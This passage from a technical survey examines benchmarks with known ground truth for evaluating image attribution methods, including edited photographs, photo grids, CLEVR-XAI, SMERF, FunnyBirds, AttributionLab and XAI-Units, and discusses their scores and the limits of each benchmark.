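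In a correct map, nearly all the attribution should be inside the region. None of the methods came close to this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of the attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a map that spread attribution evenly. Its score varied with the type of edit and was highest for watermarks. Methods also tended to highlight a watermark more readily than the empty place where one could have been, so a user who asks why a picture was classed as negative would often get a misleading map.

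Attribution in the region should also grow during training, as the network comes to depend on the edit. Only SHAP with watermarks showed this clearly. For other combinations of method and edit, the trend was weak or noisy.

This design gives much better evidence of what the network relies on than a test on backgrounds alone, but treating all attribution outside the region as an error is slightly too strict. A network might recognize a darkened centre by comparing it with its surroundings, so the surroundings would help even though they contain no information about the label by themselves. Accuracy also measures only predicted labels, so pixels elsewhere could move the class score a little without changing the prediction. Neither effect seems likely to explain the best method's 31-point shortfall, especially since a network hardly needs the surroundings to recognize a watermark.

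### Grids of ordinary photographs

Another approach leaves each photograph whole and surrounds it with photographs of other classes. In *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) arranged nine photographs, each of a different class, in a 3 by 3 grid. The map for "cow" should put its attribution in the cell with the cow photograph. The score is mass accuracy with that cell as the mask, counting only positive attribution. Random attribution in an n by n grid scores 1/n², which is 0.11 for nine cells and 0.25 for four.

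A cell includes the grass as well as the cow, unlike an object mask, so a correct map isn't penalized when the network relies on the grass. Researchers can use any labelled image collection because nobody has to draw outlines. They choose only pictures that the network classifies with high confidence, because a picture it cannot recognize on its own contains no evidence for the map to highlight.

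Böhle and colleagues designed a type of network whose class score is an exact sum of pixel contributions, and they used the grids to test those contributions. The built-in contributions scored higher than all the attribution methods they tried on the same network. The comparison is weak evidence of how those methods perform on ordinary networks, because this network was designed to produce contributions that line up with informative patterns in the image.

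The grid test remains in use. *DAVE* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for vision transformers, reports it alongside mass accuracy in object boxes.

### Disconnecting the cells

Grid scores are based on the assumption that nothing in the other cells supports the class. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) show a counterexample in which two breeds of dog are in opposite corners and the second dog influences the score for the first dog's breed. Attribution on the second dog lowers the grid score but may be correct.

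They therefore changed the network so that such influence is impossible. In their DiFull version, each cell goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the last part of the network, which computes the class scores. The weights that could connect a head to another cell are effectively zero, so any attribution in another cell is definitely wrong. Blacking out a cell instead would give a weaker guarantee, because the black patch's shape and position could still affect the output. They put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells to catch methods that mark everything resembling the class, whether or not the network uses it.

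The tests used 2 by 2 grids and ResNet-18 and VGG11 networks trained on ImageNet. On ordinary grids, the gradient, Guided Backpropagation, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did poorly at the pixel level, with positive values nearly as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. Grad-CAM did well. On the disconnected grids, the first four methods were almost perfect, while Grad-CAM marked both copies of the class, although only one could affect the score.

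Both results follow from how the methods work. The gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero, so gradient methods cannot fail there. Grad-CAM uses the same averaged weights at every position, so it cannot distinguish the two copies. In the test with disconnected cells, a map of random values confined to the correct cell would also score 1. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot assess attribution within the cell, where the correct answer is unknown.

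RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the class score changes, did poorly on both kinds of grid. A pixel in a wrong cell gets credit whenever it is visible alongside useful pixels in the correct cell.

Part of Grad-CAM's lead on ordinary grids came from having an easier task. It explains only the last step of the network, from the final convolutional layer to the class score, while the gradient methods usually trace the score back to the pixels. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to the final layer too, they did about as well as Grad-CAM.

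Blurring also closed the gap, and with a wide enough blur, pixel-level Integrated Gradients overtook Grad-CAM on VGG11. This works because the maps contain both positive and negative values, and the score counts only the positive ones. Suppose neighbouring pixels alternate between +3 and −2 in the right cell and between +2 and −3 in a wrong one. The right cell has 3/5 of the positive attribution. After averaging each pair of neighbours, the right cell is +0.5 everywhere and the wrong cell is −0.5, so the right cell has all of the positive attribution. The blurred map is better at showing which photograph supports the class, but it can no longer show which pixels do. Blurring did not help gradient times input on ResNet-18.

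*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) is an extended study that covered seven networks and added LRP, which scored higher than all the other methods on ordinary grids. But LRP's score depended heavily on a setting that controls how much extra weight positive contributions get as attribution is passed back to the pixels. The grid score counts only positive attribution, so it probably favours methods that give positive contributions extra weight.

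### What the editing costs

All these designs make the pictures less natural. Pasted objects have hard edges and appear in strange places, and a grid combines several unrelated photographs. BAM at least trains the network on the same kind of picture that it is tested on. The grid test uses an ImageNet network trained on single photographs, so it loses one of the main advantages of having a known answer. Random labels are unnatural in a different way. With r = 0.5, learning about birds does not help a network predict the labels, and a method that finds the watermark in such a network might miss it in one that also uses feathers and beaks.

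A planted feature may also be easier to find than a real shortcut, because it is usually single and compact, it works in every picture, and the researcher knows where to look. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) makes this objection to the sky and bamboo experiment. It reports that attribution methods often reveal a shortcut people already suspect but seem less effective at revealing one nobody expects. Zhou and colleagues varied how visible their edits were and found no consistent trend except for SHAP with watermarks. There, fainter marks received less attribution, although people are most likely to overlook those marks without an attribution map.

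Yang and Kim accept that success on BAM does not guarantee correct maps for real photographs. They argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, so the benchmark can rule methods out. This is fair if the failure does not come from the pasted edges or the scale of the values. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers run such a test before analysing a real network, by training a network that must use a known feature and checking that their chosen method highlights it.

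A recent design avoids some of these drawbacks by placing simple artificial objects on complex backgrounds. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) puts filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Colour, size, angle and position are random, and the test pages differ from the training pages, so memorizing a page does not help. Some shapes are very small, which makes the test hard for methods with coarse maps. The paper assumes that the network's evidence coincides with the shape. Only the shape predicts the label, but the network may recognize a triangle from one corner alone.

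## Rendered scenes and simple shapes with known relevant objects

A program can also generate the whole image. Researchers choose how many objects it contains and which of them determine the label, and the program can save an exact mask of each object. The background doesn't predict the label, as leftover scenery does in many edited photographs. But generated images look less like photographs, so it is harder to tell from a score on them how well an attribution method works in ordinary use.

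Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017) introduced an8Flower, an early dataset of this kind, in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*. They took a 3D model of a plant and changed only the feature that defines the class. One version has six classes, one for each flower colour. Another has twelve, because either the flower or the stem can have one of the six colours. They rendered each class from 40 viewpoints, then cropped and rotated the pictures to get 1,000 per class. They scored attributions by their IoU with a mask of the coloured part.

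This tests whether a map distinguishes a flower from a stem. But as Arras and colleagues point out, every image contains a single flower of the same size, so it doesn't test whether the map singles out one object among several.

### A question that selects the object

CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras and colleagues, requires an attribution map to pick out the objects relevant to a particular question. It builds on CLEVR, a collection of rendered scenes for testing networks that answer questions about images. Each scene has 3 to 10 solid shapes of varying colour, size and material at random places on a plain grey surface. The network receives an image and a question and picks one of 28 possible answers. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the map should mark that sphere. A question about a cube in the same scene requires a different map, so a method that marks every object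 cannot do well.

The benchmark has 10,000 new scenes. To get the masks, the researchers rendered each scene a second time with the lights off and a different colour for every object. They generated 39,761 simple questions, which ask for the shape, colour, size or material of one object, and 100,000 complex ones, which can also involve counting, comparisons and spatial relations.

Arras and colleagues trained a Relation Network, which passes the image through four convolutional layers and then combines pairs of locations with the question. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly. They scored maps only for correct answers, because the network may answer wrongly after using the wrong object. For example, when asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, it answered "brown". None of the maps had any attribution on the ball, and they conclude that the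 network had used a small brown cylinder instead. These maps would have failed when scored against the mask, although they probably showed what the network used.

### How the ten methods scored

The table gives the average scores on the simple questions. "Large target" covers only targets larger than 1,000 pixels in 128-by-128-pixel images. In the last column, attribution on any object counts as correct. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map. The table has eleven rows because Excitation Backprop is one setting of LRP.

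| Method | Mass, target | Rank, target | Mass, large target | Mass, any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
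| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

The average target covers only 2.6% of the image, so a uniform map would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03. Much of the difference between methods comes from the smaller targets. The gradient scores 22 points lower than Integrated Gradients over all targets, but 2 points higher on large ones.

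Size also helps explain why Grad-CAM came last. Each of the 7 by 7 cells in the network's final convolutional layer corresponds to about 330 pixels of the image. Targets of CLEVR's "small" size cover 189 pixels on average, so even one bright cell in the right place would extend past the edge of a typical small target. The question also enters this network only after the convolutional layers, so it can affect a Grad-CAM map only by changing the weights of the layer's 24 grids. Grad-CAM averages over positions to get each weight, so the weight is the same across the whole grid. Arras and colleagues also attribute Grad-CAM's poor result to this averaging.

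These are best-case scores, because the researchers chose the way of merging colour channels and each method's variant and settings by their scores on these same simple questions. They acknowledge this and say that an ideal method would need no tuning. SmoothGrad and VarGrad would have lost at least 0.10 in mass accuracy with the settings that SmoothGrad's inventors recommend. Integrated Gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.27 when the baseline was black, as its inventors had used, instead of a single grey made from the average colours of the training images.

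The grey baseline probably helps Integrated Gradients because most of the background is also grey. The method multiplies by the difference between pixel and baseline, so it gives most of the background little attribution whatever the network does. The score of 0.97 for attribution on any object is therefore less impressive than it looks. Arras and colleagues expect a similar effect for gradient times input. They scaled pixel values from 0 to 1, and think the method would have done better with values centred on zero, because the background would then have been close to zero.

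### Is attribution on the other objects a mistake?

Integrated Gradients put 26% of its attribution on objects other than the target, and LRP put 11% there. The benchmark counts this as an error, but it might not be one, because an object's apparent size depends on its distance from the camera, and a network could use other objects to judge whether a sphere is "tiny". The masks also leave out shadows, which Arras and colleagues admit could help the network recognize shapes.

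They checked their assumption with questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87 on these questions and 0.85 on all simple questions, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.70 and 0.71. They conclude that the network mainly uses the target whatever the question. This argument is somewhat circular because it uses attribution maps to confirm the ground truth that attribution maps are judged against. Changing the other objects and checking whether the output changes would give better evidence.

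The scores also conflict with the weight-scrambling test of Adebayo and colleagues, which Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backpropagation failed. Arras and colleagues suspect that scrambling takes a network too far from its real task to allow a fine comparison of methods. In their scenes, Guided Backpropagation did more than trace edges. About four fifths of the attribution it placed on objects fell on the target, which makes up only about a sixth of the objects' total area. An edge filter could not have singled out the target because it has no access to the question. This does not refute the scrambling result, which came from other networks and a different task, but it suggests that a method's maps depend more heavily on some networks than on others.

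### Several masks for one complex question

Each CLEVR question comes with a short program that finds and filters objects step by step until it produces the answer. For a simple question, the program identifies a single target. A complex question can involve several sets of objects. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unique way to decide which belong in the mask, so they made four masks for each question.

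In one example, the program finds the shiny objects, picks out the only sphere among them, and then looks for other objects the same size as that sphere. The last column gives the share of the image that each mask covers, averaged over all complex questions.

| Mask | Which objects it includes | In the example | Share of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | those the program singles out | small brown sphere | 5% |
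| First non-empty | also the last set of objects the program finds | adds a small grey cube, purple cylinder and cyan cube | 6% |
| Union | every set found along the way | adds a large purple cylinder, which is shiny | 12% |
| All objects | everything in the scene | every object | 16% |

About a tenth of the complex questions have no Unique mask because their programs never single out an object. The mass accuracy scores below also exclude counting questions, which the network answered less reliably, and existence questions whose correct answer is no, since no object matches them.

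| Method | Unique | First non-empty | Union | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gradient | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

Arras and colleagues stress that the order of the methods stays largely the same across masks, and for most of them it does. But Integrated Gradients is either 11 points behind Excitation Backprop or 1 point ahead, depending on the mask. It is about as good as Guided Backpropagation with the Unique mask and 16 points better with the Union mask.

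Even with complete control over the image, the ground truth is partly the researchers' choice, because the scene doesn't determine which mask is right. The program records how CLEVR computed the answer, but a network may reach the same answer by other steps. If the network processes every shiny object before selecting the sphere, the Union mask is closer to the truth. If it can find the sphere directly, the large cylinder should get no attribution.

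### Letters and boxes

SMERF, the benchmark that Kim and colleagues built on their baseball-bat example, uses images so simple that a network has few ways to predict the labels accurately. Each image has a black background of 64 by 64 pixels and up to three white objects in random places: a letter, a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. The letter stands for the bat, and the boxes stand for the hitter and the glove. The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 kinds of image.

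The researchers labelled these images by seven different rules and trained a separate network on each. Two of the rules use only one object. One gives the label 1 if the large box is present, and the other sets the label by whether the letter is A or B. A third rule gives the label 1 if both boxes are present. Under the other four, one box determines which other object matters. For example, if the large box is present, the label is 1 with the small box and 0 without it, but if the large box is missing, the label depends on the letter. Images with neither the large box nor a letter have no label under this rule, so the researchers left them out.

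They then tested each network on new images of every kind. Accuracy was 100% on every kind with the two one-object rules. With the other rules, it was at least 90% on every kind and usually close to 100%.

### One rule worked through

One example is the rule "1 if both boxes are present". The table is based on a chart on Kim and colleagues' poster. Each row covers three kinds of image, because the letter can be A, B or missing.

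| Boxes in the image | Label | The map should mark | The map should avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | nothing | the letter, if there is one |
| Small only | 0 | nothing | the letter, if there is one |
| Large only | 0 | nothing | the letter, if there is one |
| Both | 1 | both boxes | the letter, if there is one |

The first three rows have nothing to mark because the label is due to a missing box, which has no pixels of its own. So for this rule, only the three kinds of image with both boxes test whether a map finds the right objects.

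The main score is again mass accuracy, which Kim and colleagues compute once for the relevant objects and once for the irrelevant ones. A map succeeds if more than half of its attribution is on the relevant objects, and fails if the irrelevant objects have more than the relevant ones. Suppose an image contains both boxes and the letter A, and a map puts 0.30 of its attribution on the large box, 0.05 on the small box, 0.45 on the letter and 0.20 on the background. The map fails because the letter's 0.45 exceeds the boxes' combined 0.35. The criterion is lenient because it treats the two boxes as one region, so a map that puts 0.55 on the large box and nothing on the small one succeeds, although the label depends equally on both.

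Kim and colleagues also computed IoU, but they warn that it can hide attribution on the wrong object. In their example, every pixel of a relevant object has an attribution of 1, every pixel of an irrelevant object has 0.8, and the background has almost none. If the threshold keeps as many pixels as the relevant object has, only that object remains. The relevant object then has an IoU of 1 and the irrelevant object has an IoU of 0, even though 24% of the attribution is on the irrelevant object.

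### What happened when several objects mattered

When one object mattered, most methods had more than half of their attribution on it on average. The exceptions were the gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation. Even the better methods did worse as the image filled up. When an irrelevant object appeared, it drew attribution away from the relevant one, although the rule had not changed. Only one version of DeepLIFT, a method that compares the activity in the network with its activity on a reference image, succeeded on every kind of image under both of these rules. (This count covers only kinds that contain both relevant and irrelevant objects.)

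All methods did worse when several objects mattered. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT averaged close to the 0.5 threshold, and the scores of Grad-CAM and an approximation of SHAP fell more. Across the five rules, the only method that succeeded on every kind of image was a version of LRP, and only under the rule about both boxes. AlexNet and VGG16, two larger and older standard networks, showed the same drop.

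For the rule with the large box and the letter, thirteen of the fifteen methods and variants scored lowest on images with a large box, the letter B and no small box. The letter is irrelevant in these images, but most methods gave it more attribution than the large box. Some of that attribution may be correct, because the network had learned to use the letter in other images, and here it might still shift the class score without changing the predicted label.

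The failures matter in practice because a user doesn't know which rule the network has learned. Integrated Gradients, one of the best methods in the test, highlighted essentially every object under all seven rules. Nobody could tell from these maps alone whether a network needs both boxes or only the letter.

### Black backgrounds and baseball stadiums

Kim and colleagues then replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums and kept the same objects and rules. Each method's score on its worst kind of image dropped to well below 0.5, even when only one object mattered. Random noise in the background also lowered scores.

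They attribute the drop to noise from the background, but some methods also lost an advantage that black backgrounds had given them. Black pixels have the value zero, so gradient times input is exactly zero on them for any network. The same is true of LRP under its usual rules and of Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. If an image contains one white box on black, these methods put all their attribution on the box even if the network has random weights. The gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation do not multiply by the pixel values, and they are the four that did badly on black backgrounds. Their low scores may therefore reflect the background more than how well they explain a network.

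However, the letter and the boxes are all white, so multiplying by the pixel value doesn't help distinguish them, and attribution on the wrong object is still a real failure.

### Birds with removable parts

SMERF's ground truth comes from a labelling rule and CLEVR-XAI's from a question, so neither depends on how a particular network works. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) measures part of its ground truth on the network itself. Its dataset consists of rendered cartoon birds from 50 invented species, with 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The researchers can render the same bird in the same scene without its beak and record how far the network's class score falls.

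They also trained the network on images with parts removed, which avoids the usual problem that the network has never seen such images. For half of the training images, they removed a random number of parts, from none to all five, and counted every species that matched the remaining parts as a correct answer.

Measuring the network matters because the species have more distinguishing features than a network needs to tell them apart. Nine tails and six kinds of wings make 54 possible pairs. Among 50 species drawn at random from the 2,592 possible combinations of parts, about 40% will have a pair of tail and wings that no other species has. A network could recognize those species without using the beak, and a correct map would then leave the beak blank.

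The score for correctness compares the attribution on each part with the fall in the class score when that part is missing:

correctness = ½ + ½ · ρ

where ρ is the rank correlation over the five parts, averaged over the test images. A value of 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means that the order always agrees. The table gives correctness for three ordinary networks, with an overall score in brackets. The overall score also includes whether a map picks out enough parts for the prediction without including unimportant ones, and whether it changes properly when one asks about another species.

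| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 (0.85) | 0.59 (0.81) | 0.65 (0.82) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 (0.86) | 0.55 (0.69) | 0.70 (0.66) |
| RISE | 0.73 (0.78) | 0.56 (0.62) | 0.79 (0.77) |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 (0.69) | 0.54 (0.64) | 0.51 (0.57) |

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and method, and all were weak on correctness. The methods often found the important parts but could not reliably rank them by importance. The best correctness score, 0.79 for RISE on the transformer, corresponds to a correlation of 0.58. Grad-CAM's correlation was 0.50 on VGG16 but 0.10 on ResNet-50.

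Removing one part at a time can underestimate the importance of parts that can substitute for each other. Suppose either the beak or the tail is enough for the network to recognize a species. Removing either one hardly changes the score, so both seem unimportant, but removing both would change the prediction. A map that marked both would disagree with the measured importance. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes a simplified network that treats each part separately. They also suggest that one value per region may be too simple a description of what the network does.

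FunnyBirds also tested more realistic images, with textured parts and photographs as backgrounds, and the results hardly changed. This seems to conflict with the drop in SMERF's scores on baseball stadiums, but the way each benchmark calculates its scores may explain the difference. FunnyBirds largely compares parts of a bird with one another, so attribution spread thinly over the background has little effect on their order. SMERF divides by all the attribution in the image, so the same background attribution lowers the score directly.

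### Shapes for judging other tests

The coloured shapes on *Where's Waldo?* pages, from *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (May 2026), serve a different purpose. The paper uses them to find out which of the tests without ground truth can be trusted. It runs ten attribution methods on four networks, which reach about 99% test accuracy, and compares each map with the mask m of the shape by cosine similarity:

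similarity = (a · m) / (‖a‖ ‖m‖)

where a is the map written as a list of pixel values. It then checks which of the other tests agree with this similarity.

Average Drop, a widely used test, agreed least. It multiplies the image by the map and measures how far the class probability falls. A map that is 1 everywhere gets a perfect score because it leaves the image unchanged. ROAD agreed more. It replaces pixels with noisy blends of their surroundings, once starting from the highest attribution and once from the lowest, and compares the effects. The paper's own measure, ARCC, agreed most. It combines ROAD with a reward for small maps and a check that the map stays similar when the method runs again on the masked image.

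Cosine similarity to the shape's mask penalises a map for covering only part of the shape, even if the network uses only that part. A map that evenly marks a quarter of the shape and nothing else scores √(1/4) = 0.5. The small shapes in the dataset may also favour a measure that rewards small maps. On FunnyBirds, where measures are compared with the FunnyBirds score instead of a pixel mask, ARCC and ROAD were about equal. The evidence against Average Drop is stronger, because it came last on both datasets and gives an all-ones map a perfect score on any image.

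### What carries over to photographs

Kim and colleagues say that SMERF scores give roughly an optimistic upper bound on how well a method would do in more complicated, realistic cases, much as Yang and Kim argued for BAM. The SMERF results fit this claim, since scores fell when more objects were relevant and again when the background became a photograph. But a method can also fail a generated task because of something that matters less in photographs.

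Grad-CAM on CLEVR-XAI is probably such a case. The average target covers 2.6% of the image, whereas the ImageNet objects in Nishankar and colleagues' study covered 18%. The low score is a good reason not to use Grad-CAM for small objects, but weak evidence about how it performs on large ones. Before counting a failure against a method, one should check whether the object was smaller than the method's cells and whether the baseline suited the background.

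Success generalizes even less well, because the methods' rankings change from one generated dataset to the next. The SMERF column shows averages over the two rules where one object matters. A dash means the study did not test the method on that network.

| Method | CLEVR-XAI, mass on target | SMERF, above 0.5 | FunnyBirds, overall on VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | yes | 0.85 |
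| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | no | – |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | yes | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | yes | 0.86 |

Grad-CAM was the worst method on CLEVR-XAI and the best of the general-purpose methods on FunnyBirds with VGG16. The benchmarks use different images, networks and scores, so we cannot tell which difference caused the reversal. Photographs differ from all three benchmarks in their varied textures and blurred or hidden object edges, and a large network may combine many weak clues in them that nobody has listed. Hesse and colleagues recommend using benchmarks with natural images alongside their own.

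A generated test is more useful if it resembles the intended use in the ways known to affect scores, such as the size of the relevant region, the number of objects that jointly determine the label, the background and the type of network. For instance, a developer could test whether a method would reveal that a chest X-ray classifier relies on a side marker by drawing small letters on varied grey textures and training the hospital's type of network on them. Some labels should depend on both the letter and a second feature, because the real classifier may use the marker only in combination with something else.

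## Checking that the network uses the planted feature

Researchers who build a dataset decide which features predict the label, but not which of those features a trained network uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) raise this as an objection to scoring attribution maps on synthetic data. (This is a different Zhang from the author of the pointing game.) They ask how anyone could know whether a network that recognizes squares uses the whole square, its straight sides or only its corners.

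Many models can be equally accurate while using different information. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) starts from the same problem in tabular data, where models of nearly equal accuracy can give different attributions.

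Zhang and colleagues show the effect with a network trained on two images, one per class, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly. When they split each image in two and tested the objects separately, it got both edge objects right but only one of the two central objects. They conclude that the network ignored the centre completely, but the result shows only that both central objects got the same label, and their class scores may still have differed. Even so, the network needed only one of its two planted features to classify both images correctly.

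In May 2026, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* still treated any attribution outside the shapes on its *Where's Waldo?* pages as an error, on the grounds that its networks were highly accurate. But some of its classes differ only in whether a shape is filled or empty. To tell an empty triangle from a filled one, a network has to use the pixels inside the outline, which are background in the empty triangle. If the mask covers only the outline, a correct attribution map could have attribution outside the mask.

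### What removing a feature leaves open

The obvious check is to change the planted feature and see whether the output changes, as Yang and Kim did when they removed dogs from scenes. Kim and colleagues did this for every combination of objects in SMERF and argue that this effectively ensures that the network follows the intended rule.

Removing the planted object can show that a network uses the object, but not which pixels it uses. In SMERF, the large box is 10 by 10 pixels and the small one is 4 by 4. If the letter's strokes are thinner than five pixels, one network could detect the large box by looking for any 5-by-5 block of white. Another could look for white-to-black edges ten pixels apart, and would then depend on black pixels just outside the box. Both networks would be perfectly accurate and would change their answer when the box was removed. Their correct attribution maps would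 differ, but SMERF would score both against the same mask.

Removing smaller pieces of the box is only partly helpful. A box of 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰, so nobody can test them all. A box with its corners missing is also unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. The disconnected grids of Rao and colleagues guarantee that certain cells cannot affect the output, but they don't show which pixels matter in the cell that can.

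### A network built by hand

Zhang and colleagues therefore skipped training and set the weights themselves. In their main task, the network names the most common colour in an image. Each image contains several patches, each a different colour, on a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20).

The first part of the network recognizes colours. It uses ReLU units, which turn negative values into 0. For a whole number x, the following expression is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 if it is not:

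I₍>i₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

Subtracting two of these gives a test for one exact number N:

I_N(x) = ReLU(I₍>N−1₎(x) − I₍>N₎(x))

For N = 5, an input of 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and an input of 6 gives 1 − 1 = 0. A colour (R, G, B) needs three such tests:

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

The three tests add up to 3 only if all pass, so C is 1 for exactly the right colour and 0 for any other colour.

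The second part adds up the detections with convolutional layers, which gives one pixel count per colour. In one version, all the weights in these layers are 1. In another, some weights are random, and the researchers calculate the rest so that each pixel still counts exactly once. The last layers pass the counts on unchanged and are there only to give the network the usual structure of an image classifier. One of the networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. Finally, a softmax turns the counts z into class probabilities:

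pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

This design determines the true attribution. Each patch pixel adds 1 to the count for its colour, and the background adds nothing. For the class "red", red pixels raise the probability and pixels in the other patches lower it. The researchers therefore use one mask for positive pixels, one for negative pixels and one that combines the two.

The masks also mark every patch pixel as equally important, which is true for the counts but not for the probabilities. Suppose an image has 3 red pixels, 2 green and 1 blue, so that the probability of "red" is 0.67. Turning one green pixel into background raises it to 0.79, while doing the same to the blue pixel raises it to only 0.71. The green pixel has three times the effect of the blue one but the same value in the mask.

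### Which methods failed, and why

Zhang and colleagues combine precision and recall into one score. Precision is mass accuracy with absolute values, and recall is the average absolute attribution on the mask after scaling the map to [−1, 1]. A method fails if the combined score, 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), is below 0.5. One failure refutes the claim that a method works on every network of this kind, but a pass doesn't prove it.

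DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the patches but gave neighbouring pixels of similar colour attributions with opposite signs. It passed when the researchers ignored the signs and failed when they scored positive and negative pixels separately.

LIME divides an image into regions, hides various combinations of them, and fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs. Every pixel in a region gets the same attribution, so the result depends on how well the regions match the patches. LIME failed when the regions came from the Felzenszwalb algorithm and passed when they came from SAM.

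Grad-CAM passed an easier version of the test. The researchers scored it only on positive pixels because it cannot show negative evidence, and they blurred the mask to allow for its coarse maps.

Integrated Gradients and Occlusion failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour. This may be because the researchers added channels to the network that respond to any colour outside the design, including black, and connect at random to the counting layers. They added them to imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar images. With these channels switched on, painting a background pixel black can change the output, so Occlusion would be reporting a real effect. It fails the test because the mask is based on a different comparison. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should put more work into finding the right settings for existing methods than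 into inventing new ones. But an ordinary photograph has no known background colour to use as the baseline.

The extra channels also made it possible to check the tests that need no ground truth. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's ranking of the methods and the ranking by the positive mask. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of N pixels and compares the change in output with the sum of the removed pixels' attributions.

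| Test | Extra channels off | Extra channels on |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With the channels on, the insertion ranking was practically unrelated to the mask-based ranking. This supports the older complaint that such tests partly measure how a network reacts to unfamiliar images.

### One behaviour at a time

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) borrows the unit test from software engineering, where programmers check one small function at a time. Each of its tests for tabular data pairs a hand-built network with a dataset and isolates one kind of behaviour.

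One test uses conflicting features, where a switch c in the network cancels the effect of a feature x. Lee and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts a patient's risk of death. A normal temperature usually lowers the predicted risk, but it should have no effect if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. In a simple case, the unit f(x, c) = ReLU(2x − 100c) with x = 3 outputs 6 when the switch is off and 0 when it is on.

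With the switch on, Lee and colleagues would calculate the true attributions by setting the switch to zero first and then the feature:

attribution of c = f(3, 1) − f(3, 0) = 0 − 6 = −6

attribution of x = f(3, 0) − f(0, 0) = 6 − 0 = 6

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives both features an attribution of 0. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input, the value inside the ReLU is α(6 − 100), which is never positive, so the gradient is always zero. In the experiment, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient times input each had a mean squared error of 0.175, compared with 0.055 for a method that estimates Shapley values (the attributions SHAP approximates) by sampling.

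However, the true attributions depend on the order of removal. If x is removed first, the output stays at 0 throughout, so both features get 0 and Integrated Gradients is exactly right. Shapley values average the two orders and give 3 and −3. All three answers satisfy completeness, since each pair adds up to 0, the change in output. In this example, the squared error of the Shapley values is a quarter of that of the all-zero answer. In the experiment, the sampling method's error was just under a third of the gradient methods' error, so much of the sampling method's error probably comes from the order that Lee and colleagues chose. Their order is sensible if the aim is to reveal the conflict, but the network doesn't require it.

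Another test includes features that add the same amount to every class score. These features cannot change the class probabilities, so any attribution to them is an error. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the widely used library Captum, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalization step that Captum applied at the wrong stage. After they corrected it, the error was zero.

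### Do hand-built networks tell us about trained ones?

The main objection to such tests is that nobody uses hand-built networks, so a method's results on them may not carry over. Lee and colleagues accept this limitation but reply that only a hand-built network is guaranteed to behave as intended, and that their tests imitate situations that occur in practice, such as conflicting features. They also supply trained networks for the same tasks, so that users can compare the two.

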